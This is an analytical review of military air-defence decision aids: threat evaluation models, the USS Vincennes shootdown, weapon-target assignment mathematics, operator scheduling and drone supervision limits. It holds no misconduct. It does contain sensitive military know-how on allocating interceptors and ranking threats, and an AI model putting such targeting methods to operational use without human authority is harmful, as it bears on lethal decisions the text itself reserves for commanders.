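Kinematic evaluation works best against an object that cannot change course. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, relies on this limitation. Once its motor has burned out, an unguided rocket follows a path that depends on its speed, angle of climb, gravity and air resistance. A radar tracks the rocket early in its flight, and a computer extends the path to the ground. The battery engages the rocket if the predicted impact point lies in a town or another defended area, but can let it fall in open country or the sea to save an interceptor.

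Without air resistance, a rocket launched at speed *v* and angle *θ* would land at a distance of *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An error of 1 per cent in the speed therefore changes the predicted range by about 2 per cent, or 400 metres for a rocket that flies 20 km. Wind and drag add to the error, but it shrinks as the radar tracks the rocket, because less of the path remains to predict. The defenders can also draw the protected area slightly wider than the town and accept a few unnecessary interceptor launches.

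Iron Dome hardly needs to assess intent, the most difficult part of threat evaluation, because a rocket that will land on a school is a threat to the school whatever its crew wanted to hit. Its success does not carry over to drones, cruise missiles or guided rockets, because these can turn and so their operators' intent matters. The familiar success rates for Iron Dome usually give the share of engaged rockets that the interceptors destroyed, which makes them a poor measure of its threat evaluation. A better measure would be how many of the rockets it left alone came down where it had predicted.

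### Bayesian and evidential networks

For aircraft that can turn, evaluation has to use probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as whether a track is hostile, what type it is and whether it answers the radio, with arrows from each variable to those it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. When a report comes in, the software uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the connected variables.

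Suppose that 5 per cent of the unknown aircraft near a port are hostile. A hostile aircraft stays silent on the radio 90 per cent of the time, and a civil one 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because its pilot is listening to another frequency. It is tempting to treat a silent aircraft as 90 per cent likely to be hostile. But of 1,000 such aircraft, 50 are hostile and 45 of those are silent, while 950 are civil and 285 of those are silent. Only 45 of the 330 silent aircraft are hostile, which is about 14 per cent. In symbols,

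P(hostile | silent) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14.

The starting probability, or prior, matters as much as the radio silence. If half of the unknown aircraft were hostile, the same silence would raise the probability that an aircraft is hostile to 75 per cent. Someone has to choose that prior, and last month's traffic is a poor basis for choosing it on the first night of a war.

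Further evidence can change the result quickly. If a silent aircraft also turns towards the port, and 80 per cent of hostile but only 10 per cent of civil aircraft would do that, the probability that it is hostile rises from 14 to about 56 per cent. This calculation assumes that silence and turning are independent among hostile aircraft and among civil ones. They may not be, because an electrical failure could silence a civil aircraft and also make its pilot turn towards the nearest runway, which might be beside the port. A network can represent the failure as a common cause only if its designers anticipated it.

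Roux and van Vuuren carry the calculation on to the probability that an aircraft will destroy a particular asset. For a known combination of aircraft, weapon and attack technique, the core of their model is a product:

P(kill) ≈ P(attack) × P(hit, given an attack) × P(kill, given a hit).

The probability of attack reflects intent, the probability of a hit reflects the attacker's capability, and the third probability reflects how vulnerable the asset is. Multiplying probabilities of 0.14, 0.5 and 0.6, for example, gives about 0.04. Since the defenders seldom know which combination they face, the full model calculates a weighted sum over all the combinations the enemy might use. It estimates the probability of attack partly by comparing the flight with templates of known attack techniques, each consisting of an approach, a manoeuvre, and then steadying, aiming and releasing the weapon.

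Probability models of threat require detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and habits, which the enemy hides. Roux and van Vuuren suggest starting from intelligence reports and expert opinion, and they note that hit probabilities typically come from the weapon's manufacturer. Taşdemir and Atan add that records of real strikes are scarce and usually secret. An output of 0.04 may therefore look like a measurement when it is based on several people's guesses. Roux and van Vuuren propose running the probability model in the background, alongside flags and kinematic measures, and alerting the operator when one combination becomes clearly more likely than the others.

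Evidential networks are designed to show how much of a probability reflects ignorance. They can assign some of the weight of evidence to "hostile", some to "civil" and the rest to "either". With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the evidence supports hostility to a degree of at least 0.2 and at most 0.7. A Bayesian calculation would have to divide the uncommitted 0.5 between the two possibilities. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence research report, applies the method to naval combat with software that earlier researchers had used only for air threats. According to the report, representing ignorance should make the rankings more realistic, but it also makes the mathematics much more complicated. The threat model is a prototype, so the expected improvement still needs testing.

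Intervals do not always determine a ranking. If one track's interval runs from 0.2 to 0.7 and another's from 0.4 to 0.5, a cautious officer might rank the wider one higher because it could be worse, while another officer might prefer the track with more evidence that it is a threat. Both rankings would be reasonable, but a single list shows only one of them.

### Scores learned from examples

A neural network can learn to score threats from examples, without anyone writing the rules or the probability tables. Taşdemir and Atan compiled 223 targets from the results of 56 earlier studies and described each one by 26 criteria, including distance, speed, altitude, type and response to identification signals. The earlier studies supplied 1,552 of the 5,798 values, and Taşdemir and Atan filled in the other 73 per cent from similar targets. They then trained a small network, with ten neurons in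 its hidden layer, on 70 per cent of the targets. On the 20 per cent they kept for testing, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the scores it was supposed to reproduce.

That correlation is weak evidence that the network can recognise danger. The data did not record whether any target attacked. The scores blended the threat values in the earlier studies with a weighted sum of the 26 criteria, so the network was partly relearning a formula from the formula's own inputs. The researchers also used similarity of threat score to fill in missing values, which leaked information about the scores into the inputs. A high correlation was therefore likely even if the scores were unrelated to real attacks.

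The study's demonstration ranks five simulated aircraft, from a bomber at 0.73 down to an aircraft for attacking air defences at 0.59. A related problem is that Taşdemir and Atan list no distance to the air defence system for any of the five, so the software had to fill in values for the most heavily weighted criterion. They acknowledge that they have not fully tested the network on the noisy and incomplete data of real combat, and that its workings are hard to inspect.

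They also asked 38 experts to rank twenty types of target and found wide disagreement. They averaged the rankings to reduce differences between people and countries. Averaging may well reduce the differences that are mistakes, but others reflect real differences in what people have to defend. For example, a low, slow drone can be a nuisance at an army camp and a disaster at a fuel terminal, so an average of the two judgements would overstate the threat to the camp and understate the threat to the terminal.

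One of the 26 criteria raises a target's threat score when little is known about it, so that faint or poorly observed tracks are not overlooked. This is sensible for deciding where to point a camera but dangerous for deciding whom to shoot at, because a civil aircraft with a poor radar track would get a higher threat score for that reason alone. A model that learned to score threats for both purposes would need at least two outputs. It would also need to learn from many tracks with known outcomes, and peacetime data include many harmless flights but very few attacks.

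### The cues that naval officers use

Between the late 1990s and 2002, researchers working for the US Navy studied how experienced air defence personnel judge threats. Their participants had served at sea in the combat information centres of Aegis ships, for an average of about three and a half years. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise the results. The researchers identified 18 cues, but participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them for any one aircraft. The six most important, in order, were:

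1. where the aircraft came from
2. its response to IFF ("identify friend or foe"), a system of coded radio signals
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. closeness to a civil air route
6. radar emissions from the aircraft.

Range, speed and closest point of approach were among the 18 but not among these six. But in the literature Taşdemir and Atan reviewed, distance and speed were the most common criteria, and far fewer studies used IFF. The officers were mostly working out what the aircraft was, while many published models start with a hostile aircraft and estimate how urgent the threat is. A ranking based on kinematics can therefore be right about urgency and still look wrong to an officer who is trying to identify the aircraft.

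Participants first guessed the type of aircraft, which brought to mind a template of expected behaviour. An airliner, for instance, should be flying high, in an air route and answering with a civil code. The better the data matched the template, the lower the threat rating. When something did not match, participants kept their template and fitted the conflicting data into it, offering an explanation in about 36 per cent of such cases. A single conflict in one of the six main cues could change a rating, whereas the overall pattern of the data had less influence.

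Liebhaber and Feher's model imitates this procedure. It checks the six main cues first and checks others only if something unexpected turns up. Each value then moves the rating up or down on a scale from 1 to 7. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. The ratings of a rule-based program built on the model correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers and fell within the officers' own spread. If the test was an ordinary two-sided one, the reported significance level (p = .022) implies that the comparison covered only about ten tracks. Agreement with officers also does not show that the ratings are accurate, because software that reproduces the officers' ratings faithfully will reproduce their errors, including the reluctance to give up a first guess.

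### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its regular route from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and used the Aegis combat system. In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the investigators found the crew had misinterpreted the system's data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing.

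Setting the crew's information beside Liebhaber and Feher's six main cues shows how an airliner came to look like a fighter.

| Cue | What the crew had | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Take-off from Bandar Abbas, which fighters also used | A scheduled flight, 27 minutes late |
| IFF | A military code as well as a civil one | The airliner sent only the civil code |
| Intelligence | Warnings of an attack around 4 July; F-14 fighters newly at Bandar Abbas | The flight had nothing to do with either |
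| Altitude | Reports of a descent | A steady climb |
| Air route | 3 or 4 miles from the centre line | Inside a corridor 20 miles wide |
| Radar emissions | None that identified it | None to be expected of a fighter's radar |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had set the IFF interrogation area over Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the track unless he moved it by hand. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, thinks an F-14 on the ground most likely sent the signal. A sailor then looked for the flight in the civil timetable and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

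The altitude error is harder to explain, and Crowe called it the most puzzling mistake. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A watchstander then reported a descent, and the captain decided to fire within 20 to 30 seconds, while the airliner was above 13,000 feet. The investigators never reconciled the report with the recorded data. The watchstander may have misread the track, since crews under stress confuse climbing tracks with descending ones.

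Cox gives a different account. Vincennes had been following the airliner as track 4474, but the frigate USS Sides was following it as track 4131, and the computer kept the frigate's number. It then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. On this account, the disaster was only partly a misreading of correct data. Every altitude in the system was correct, but the system had reassigned 4474 to a different aircraft, and the people using the number had not noticed.

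Crowe argued that these errors probably made no difference. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way, because it was flying straight at him at five or six miles a minute, it did not answer, and he had less than five minutes to decide. His orders also inclined him to fire early. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy had stressed to captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. If Crowe was right, better identification would have helped only by positively establishing that the aircraft was not a threat, because unidentified aircraft were already assumed hostile.

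The crew of Sides had similar information and came to the opposite conclusion. Its captain, David Carlson, pointed a missile radar at the aircraft to provoke a reaction and got none. Since the aircraft was also climbing and emitting nothing like an F-14's radar, he took it for an airliner. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Vincennes, which was in a gunfight when Sides was not, but it shows that the available evidence could support the right answer. Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with Aegis, had better information.

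The airliner's silence was weaker evidence than Crowe acknowledged. By Cox's count, Vincennes sent seven warnings on the military distress frequency, three on the international one and none on the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was busy talking. Silence distinguishes hostile from civil aircraft only if civil pilots usually hear the call. If they are as likely as an attacker to stay silent, silence does not change the 5 per cent in the earlier example.

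The shootdown and the attack on Stark both prompted the Navy to look for better decision aids. Later shootdowns by Patriot missile batteries involved a different danger, automation bias, in which crews follow a machine's wrong classification. For Aegis, Crowe recommended work on the displays, including a way to show on the large screen whether a track was climbing or descending. Liebhaber and Feher proposed a window that lists every cue, with evidence that raises the threat rating on one side and evidence that lowers it on the other. It gives the rating as high, medium or low, because officers felt that a number implied too much precision. Liebhaber and Feher had not yet run a usability study of the design. On Vincennes, such a window would have listed the steady climb as evidence against an attack, but only if the crew had selected track 4131. If they had selected 4474, it would have shown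 the descending Navy jet. The proposed window also displays each track's earlier numbers, which experienced officers had requested.

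## Task prioritisation

Task prioritisation means deciding which jobs come first, who or what does them, and which ones to drop. Even if the port's software ranks every track correctly, the ranking doesn't give the defenders an order of work, because the most dangerous aircraft may be too far away to engage while a less dangerous one is about to leave the range of the only gun that covers it. To make these decisions, software also needs information that a threat value leaves out, such as how long a job takes, its deadline, its cost and who is free to do it.

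Much of this information concerns time. In Lötter and van Vuuren's (2016) *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence*, a weapon can engage a threat only during a fire window, which depends on the terrain, the weather, the weapon's position and the threat's predicted path. The crew also needs set-up time before it can fire, and a gunner who has to guide the rounds is busy until they arrive. In one example, one weapon has ten possible windows against one threat. Lötter and van Vuuren choose among such windows with a method for planning delivery routes, treating weapons as vans, threats as customers and ammunition as goods.

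In *A multiobjective approach towards weapon assignment in a ground-based air defence environment*, Lötter, Nieuwoudt and van Vuuren (2013) asked South African military experts to choose weapons for approaching threats and explain their choices. The answers yielded 14 factors, including ammunition stocks, reaction times, line of sight and the ability to fire at night. Nearly all describe the weapons or the surroundings, so an officer with only a threat list would lack most of what these experts considered.

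### Assigning interceptors to threats

The weapon-target assignment problem is the mathematical form of deciding what should shoot at what. Each threat *j* has a value *V*ⱼ, the harm it will do if it gets through, and interceptor *i* destroys it with probability *p*ᵢⱼ. The aim, as Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003) formulate it in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, amounts to minimising

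Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ),

where the product covers only the interceptors that go to threat *j*, and no interceptor goes to more than one threat. The product is the probability that they all miss, so the sum is the expected surviving harm. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the misses are independent. Two interceptors that rely on the same faulty radar track may miss together, and the formula then exaggerates the benefit of sending both.

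For example, a cruise missile heading for the fuel terminal would do 10 units of harm, and a drone heading for the quay would do 6. Interceptor 1 destroys the missile with probability 0.7 and the drone with probability 0.6. Interceptor 2 homes in on heat, so it destroys the missile with probability 0.6 but the drone, whose small engine gives off little heat, with probability only 0.1.

| Assignment | Expected harm from the missile | Expected harm from the drone | Total |
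|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor 1 to the missile, 2 to the drone | 3.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Interceptor 2 to the missile, 1 to the drone | 4.0 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Both to the missile | 1.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Both to the drone | 10.0 | 2.2 | 12.2 |

An officer working down the threat list would assign interceptor 1 to the missile and interceptor 2 to the drone, for a total expected harm of 8.4. *A Survey on Weapon Target Allocation Models and Applications*, by Ghanbari, Mohammadnia and colleagues, calls this the threat-by-threat approach and contrasts it with assigning weapons to all the threats together. An officer who considered both threats together would swap the interceptors, reducing the expected harm to 6.4. Interceptor 1 is only slightly better than interceptor 2 against the missile but far better against the drone, so using it on the drone prevents more harm, although the drone is the lesser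 threat.

Small errors in the data can change the best assignment. If interceptor 2's true chance against the missile were 0.45 instead of 0.6, sending both interceptors at the missile would leave less expected harm (7.65 units) than swapping would (7.9 units). A commander therefore has reason to ask how large an error in the hit probabilities would change the recommendation.

*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) treats weapon cost as a second objective, which usually leaves several defensible assignments instead of a single best one. In the port example, firing nothing leaves 16 units of expected harm, the best use of one interceptor leaves 9, and the best use of both leaves 6.4. Firing both prevents 2.6 more units than firing one. Software can calculate that difference, but the commander has to judge whether it justifies using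 a second interceptor that she may need against another attack before morning.

Minimising the value of surviving threats can also be the wrong aim. Suppose two missiles are heading for the fuel terminal and two for the quay, any hit destroys its target, and the port has two interceptors that never miss. If all four missiles have the same value, the formula gives the same result whichever two the defenders shoot down. But shooting down one from each pair loses both the terminal and the quay, while shooting down both missiles of one pair saves one of them. Ghanbari and colleagues therefore distinguish this target-based defence from asset-based defence, which maximises the expected value of surviving assets. Asset-based defence requires knowing where each threat is heading, so it suits ballistic weapons better than aircraft that can turn. It may also mean deliberately leaving a less valuable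 place undefended, which a commander should decide before the attack.

### Computing an assignment

Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving in 1986 that the problem of assigning interceptors to threats is NP-complete. This means that no known method is sure to solve every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If defenders can assign each of 20 different interceptors to any of 20 threats or hold it back, there are 21²⁰ possible assignments, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

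Exact methods use branch and bound to avoid checking every assignment. The program divides the assignments into groups, calculates a limit that no assignment in a group can beat, and discards the group if it has already found an assignment better than that limit. Ahuja and colleagues calculate one such limit by assuming that every interceptor is as effective against each threat as the best interceptor for that threat. In the port example, this would leave 3.0 units from the missile and 2.4 from the drone, so no real assignment can leave less than 5.4. If the program had already found the assignment that leaves 6.4, any further improvement could be at most one unit.

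Using several such bounds, Ahuja and colleagues solved cases of up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and found nearly optimal answers for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports exact solutions in seconds for problems that previously took hours, and a method that can handle 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. For a port with a dozen interceptors, the theoretical hardness of the static problem is now a minor concern, and the harms and hit probabilities used in the calculation deserve more scrutiny.

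Simple rules remain useful where computing power or communication is scarce. The maximum marginal return rule repeatedly makes whichever single assignment prevents the most additional harm. Ghanbari and colleagues note that it is optimal if all the weapons are identical, which they are not in the port example. There, the rule first assigns interceptor 1 to the missile, which prevents 7 units of harm. Interceptor 2 would then prevent 1.8 more units at the missile but only 0.6 at the drone, so it is also assigned to the missile, leaving 7.2 units of harm in total. This is better than the result of working down the threat list, but worse than that of the best assignment.

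### Firing in rounds

A static version of the problem has a fixed set of weapons and threats and a single round of firing. In a dynamic version, the defenders fire, see what survives and fire again. Suppose they have two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying a missile. They destroy the missile with probability 0.91 whether they fire both at once or fire the second only if the first misses. Waiting uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of two, but it requires time for a second shot and a reliable way to tell whether the first one hit.

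Solving a static problem at each stage does not necessarily solve the dynamic one. Lötter and van Vuuren repeat the criticism that the best-known dynamic model, published by Hosein and Athans in 1989, merely solves a static problem repeatedly. If the port has only interceptor 1 left and the drone is in range, the best immediate use is to fire at the drone, which prevents 3.6 units of harm. If the cruise missile will come into range 40 seconds later, saving the interceptor for it prevents 7 units. But holding fire relies on the forecast, and the missile may never come.

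*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a defence that fires a fixed number of interceptors per round and learns only at the end of each round which threats remain. The paper compares three aims: clearing all the threats as soon as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them all by a deadline, and making as many useful shots as possible before a deadline. The choice matters because a ship that one missile can sink gains little from destroying nine out of ten, whereas a defence that expects further attacks needs to avoid wasting shots.

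The most surprising result concerns fair allocation, a rule that spreads fire evenly over the remaining threats and ignores how hard each one is to hit. It is optimal for all three aims if the threats are equally hard to hit, or if the defenders can fire only two interceptors per round. If firepower grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the rule's average clearing time exceeds the optimum by at most a constant number of rounds, however many threats there are. Spreading fire works well because a second interceptor fired at the same threat in the same round is wasted if the first one would have hit. Rules that account for how hard each threat is to hit came close to the optimum in the numerical experiments.

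Two assumptions in Chen and colleagues' model limit how far these results apply to the port. Threats differ in difficulty but not in the harm they would do, so spreading fire evenly does not neglect any particularly valuable place. The defenders must also fire everything available in each round, so they cannot save interceptors for later. Still, the results suggest that spreading fire evenly is a sensible fallback when the software's estimates of difficulty are doubtful.

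*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model for dynamic assignment. Exact solvers and simple rules already handle the arithmetic well, so a language model would have to be useful for tasks they don't cover, such as turning a commander's written orders into values and limits.

### The operator's queue

The port's watch officer can do only one thing at a time, so her attention needs scheduling as much as the interceptors do. Three tasks appear on her screen at once.

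| Task | Duration | Deadline | Loss if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a silent aircraft | 60 s | 120 s | 10 |
| Warn a ferry | 20 s | 30 s | 4 |
| Redirect a camera | 30 s | 110 s | 6 |

If she works in order of importance, she identifies the aircraft by 60 seconds, redirects the camera by 90 and warns the ferry by 110, 80 seconds too late. If she works in order of deadline, she warns the ferry by 20 seconds, redirects the camera by 50 and identifies the aircraft by 110. She then meets every deadline, although she does the most important task last.

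If one person has a fixed set of tasks and some order meets every deadline, then doing the tasks in order of deadline also meets every deadline. If a schedule meets every deadline but has two neighbouring tasks out of deadline order, they can be swapped without making either late. The task with the earlier deadline finishes sooner than before. The other finishes when the pair used to finish, which was by the earlier deadline and therefore by its own. Repeating such swaps puts all the tasks in deadline order without making any late.

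But deadline order leaves only ten seconds to spare for identifying the aircraft, which has the most important deadline. If every task takes 10 per cent longer than expected, she finishes at 121 seconds and misses that deadline by one second, at a loss of 10. She could instead warn the ferry, identify the aircraft and then redirect the camera, which also meets all three deadlines if the estimates are right. With the same overrun, she would be late with the camera instead, at a loss of 6. Software that treats its duration estimates as exact would not rank this order above the first.

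Now a rescue helicopter asks to cross the area. Answering takes 15 seconds, the deadline is 60 seconds, and the penalty for a late answer is 3. The four tasks together take 125 seconds, while the last deadline is at 120, so no order can meet them all. If the officer works in deadline order, the three lesser tasks are completed on time, but the identification, which is the most important, again comes last and finishes five seconds late.

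The software therefore needs a rule for dropping work. A good rule is to find the sets of tasks whose removal would let the officer finish the rest on time, and drop the one with the smallest total loss. Here that is the helicopter's request, at a loss of 3. This works better than dropping the task with the lowest loss per second of effort, which here would be the identification. It has a loss of 10 for 60 seconds, or about 0.17 per second, while the other three tasks all come to 0.2. There are only 16 sets to check with four tasks and more than a million with 20, which is still manageable for a computer, though not for a person under pressure.

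The loss of 3 applies only if the helicopter can wait or go round. If it is carrying an injured sailor, both the figure and the schedule are wrong. A dropped task should therefore stay on the screen, with the reason it was dropped, so that the officer can put it back or pass it to a colleague.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Uncrewed vehicles also add to the queue, since each one needs attention from time to time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can handle, is

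fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a patrol drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can manage 120 / 30 + 1 = 5 drones, a number called the fan-out. While the operator attends to one drone, the other four work alone. Interaction time is hard to observe because part of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured fan-out and how long the robots stayed active, and used the equation to calculate the interaction effort.

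Five drones would keep this operator busy every second only if they needed her strictly in turn. In practice, two will sometimes need her at once, and one will have to wait. If both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions, standard queueing theory predicts that each drone will wait about 37 seconds on average for its 30 seconds of attention. The operator would still be idle for a fifth of the time, so idle time is poor evidence that the team could be larger.

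Cummings corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue list three kinds of waiting in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (2009), a presentation for a course at MIT. A vehicle waits during the interaction, while the operator understands and solves its problem, in the queue, while she deals with other vehicles, and before she notices that its situation has changed, which they call a wait due to situation awareness.

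The wait in the queue depends on the number of drones, so each team size requires its own calculation. With four drones, the average wait is about 24 seconds and the corrected fan-out is 120 / (30 + 24) + 1, or about 3.2, so four are too many. With three, the wait drops to 14 seconds and the fan-out is about 3.7, so three are manageable. If the operator also takes 20 seconds on average to notice that a drone needs attention, the limit falls to two, compared with five under the original formula.

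Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, examined how including waiting times changed the predicted number of vehicles one person could control, using a simulation of identical, independent aircraft. Including the waits lowered predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, enough to reduce a team of twelve aircraft to four. Most of the waiting came from loss of situation awareness. They also studied a highly automated system that used management by exception, in which the machine proceeds unless the operator objects. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent because operators took time to notice problems, even though this system should have reduced queuing and interactions.

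These percentages suggest that improving alerts may sometimes increase capacity more than making aircraft more independent. However, they compare two versions of a model, so they do not show how many aircraft a military crew could safely supervise. The formula is also difficult to apply to mixed teams, because it has a single neglect time and a single interaction time. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator supervises air, surface and underwater vehicles while protecting an asset from several enemies. An underwater vehicle may need attention rarely but for a long time, and several aircraft could run into trouble while the operator attends to it.

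### Auctions among uncrewed vehicles

Vehicles that divide tasks among themselves need fewer instructions from the operator. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes the consensus-based auction algorithm, in which each vehicle calculates how well it could do each available task and bids for the best one. Neighbouring vehicles then exchange the highest bids they know of. A vehicle that finds a higher bid than its own gives up that task and bids for another, and the rounds continue until the whole network agrees. The system needs no central computer, so the allocation has no single point of failure.

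The auction method works poorly when several weapons may share a threat. If the two interceptors at the port bid the harm each could prevent, interceptor 1 bids 7 for the missile and interceptor 2 bids 6. Interceptor 1 wins, and interceptor 2 takes the drone, where it prevents only 0.6 units of harm. The auction gives the same total of 8.4 as working down the threat list.

Mammadov and colleagues let the interceptors bid their marginal return, which is the additional harm they would prevent given what the others are already doing. Under this rule, interceptor 2 joins the attack on the missile, which prevents another 1.8 units of harm and lowers the total to 7.2. Interceptors may also propose changes to the current assignment. If interceptor 1 leaves the missile for the drone, the expected harm from the missile rises by 2.8 but that from the drone falls by 3.6, so the interceptors make the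 change and reach the best total, 6.4. In other cases, changing one assignment at a time can fail to reach the best total.

The network can accept several changes per round to reduce the number of messages. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains from non-conflicting bids add up. This holds because the total is a sum over threats, so changes that affect different threats do not alter one another's value. Each vehicle needs to share only the identity and value of the targets, without revealing its own weapons. Sending fewer radio messages also makes the vehicles harder for an enemy to locate. In simulations, the method produced better assignments with less communication than both the original auction and a method from game theory.

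Simulated vehicles can be relied on to report their chances of hitting a target accurately, but a real vehicle with a damaged sensor might overestimate its chances and so win every auction for targets it then misses. If jamming splits the network, the vehicles in each half can agree among themselves while both halves fire at the same missile. Auctions also reduce the time the operator spends interacting with the vehicles, but they may reduce situation awareness too, because half the vehicles may change tasks while the operator is looking away from the screen.

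### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change, so that people keep a task when they have time for it and the machine takes over when they do not. Crandall and Cummings, in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, treat the timing of these adjustments as a separate question from how many robots a team should have and how autonomous they should be. They propose several classes of measurements to answer all three questions, because a team can have a suitable average level of autonomy and still change levels at the wrong moments.

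The software could take over the helicopter's request as soon as the officer can no longer meet every deadline by handling the tasks in her queue in order of deadline. This would reduce her work from 125 seconds to 110. But she may have to read what the software told the pilot, and if that takes more than ten seconds, she would still miss the identification deadline.

Other designs react to the operator's mistakes or to signs of strain such as a raised heart rate. A mistake is an unambiguous trigger, but it may already have caused harm. A raised heart rate can mean overload or just that an attack has begun. A forecast based on the queue provides an earlier trigger, but it depends on the duration estimates and omits any work that the software does not track, such as a telephone call from the harbour master.

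A single threshold can also make the software take a task, return it a few seconds later and take it again. Designers can prevent this by using two thresholds. For example, the machine might take over when the schedule is five seconds late and return the task only when the officer has 20 seconds to spare. The officer still needs a clear signal of who is responsible for what. Cummings and Mitchell's finding about management by exception supports this, because their operators lost time noticing problems even when the division of labour stayed the same.

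The commander should decide in advance which tasks the software may take over from her staff. It could answer routine requests whenever the queue is too long, but it should not give permission to fire over the town, a decision she kept for herself that night. Otherwise an enemy could send enough aircraft to overload the staff and cause the software to take over decisions she had reserved for people.

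### Ammunition resupply and the air tasking cycle

Larger headquarters face similar scheduling problems over hours and days. Both cases Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined mainly involve allocating scarce transport and weapons to jobs with deadlines.

To resupply artillery units with ammunition, the US Army first forecasts what they will need from the planned targets, the pace of operations and the enemy situation. It then collects reports of what they have on hand and have used, with projections for up to 72 hours ahead. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff officers check the figures, write an order and plan the distribution, which involves finding trucks and crews, choosing passable roads and coordinating with the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross.

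Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending the Maven Smart System, which already holds the planned targets, so that each change to the fire plan updates a draft ammunition order. A commander would review the draft and send it when ready. With data on roads and threats, the software could also produce a delivery plan in minutes. A person would still have to set the priorities, because a battery about to support an attack may need the first truck more than the battery with the fewest shells.

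American commanders use the joint air tasking cycle to plan a day of air missions. It starts 72 hours before the flying begins, and its stages overlap.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive for air operations |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A prioritised list of targets |
| Choice of weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | A master plan of aircraft, weapons and timings |
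| Production of orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and its supporting documents |

The prioritised target list resembles the port's threat list. Most of the remaining work is turning the target list into a plan. Each target needs a suitable weapon, an aircraft that can carry it and a crew. Many missions also need escorts, jamming or rescue aircraft, and all have to refuel from tankers at particular times. The list closes 36 hours before flying starts. Adding a target after that takes aircraft from other missions, which then need new tankers, timings and radio frequencies. A separate process handles urgent targets, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. One of the two researchers saw these delays repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

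Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce an allocation in minutes. Including human review and revision, this step might take a few hours instead of the 12 to 18 implied by a 2005 Air Force study, but nobody has measured that improvement. If the step took three hours, the cycle would shorten by at most 9 to 15 hours, so cutting the 72-hour cycle to one day would also require savings at other stages. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also expect savings in developing targets and producing orders, but doubt that software can reliably choose the weapons and plan the tactics for each target.

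They compare the allocation to the scheduling that FedEx, UPS and Amazon do every day. This comparison supports their claim that algorithms for problems of this size exist, as does Lötter and van Vuuren's use of delivery routes for air defence. But a parcel company can send a late package the next day, and it does not operate under attack. An air mission may also depend on a tanker, an escort and a jamming aircraft all arriving on time, so one failure can cancel several missions. A plan that keeps some tankers in reserve may therefore be better than one that uses every aircraft efficiently.

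Having everyone work from the same list also matters more than speed. Staffs at different headquarters currently keep copies of the target list in spreadsheets and slides. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy could still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single, continuously updated list would reduce that danger, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count this among the benefits of their proposal.

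The software needs routine information about its own side as well as a current target list. In one example, a target requires four cruise missiles of a type that only qualified pilots may use. The software finds a squadron with two free pilots and two F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. The mission appears feasible, but the squadron holds the record of the pilots' qualifications, so someone has to call and ask whether they are qualified.

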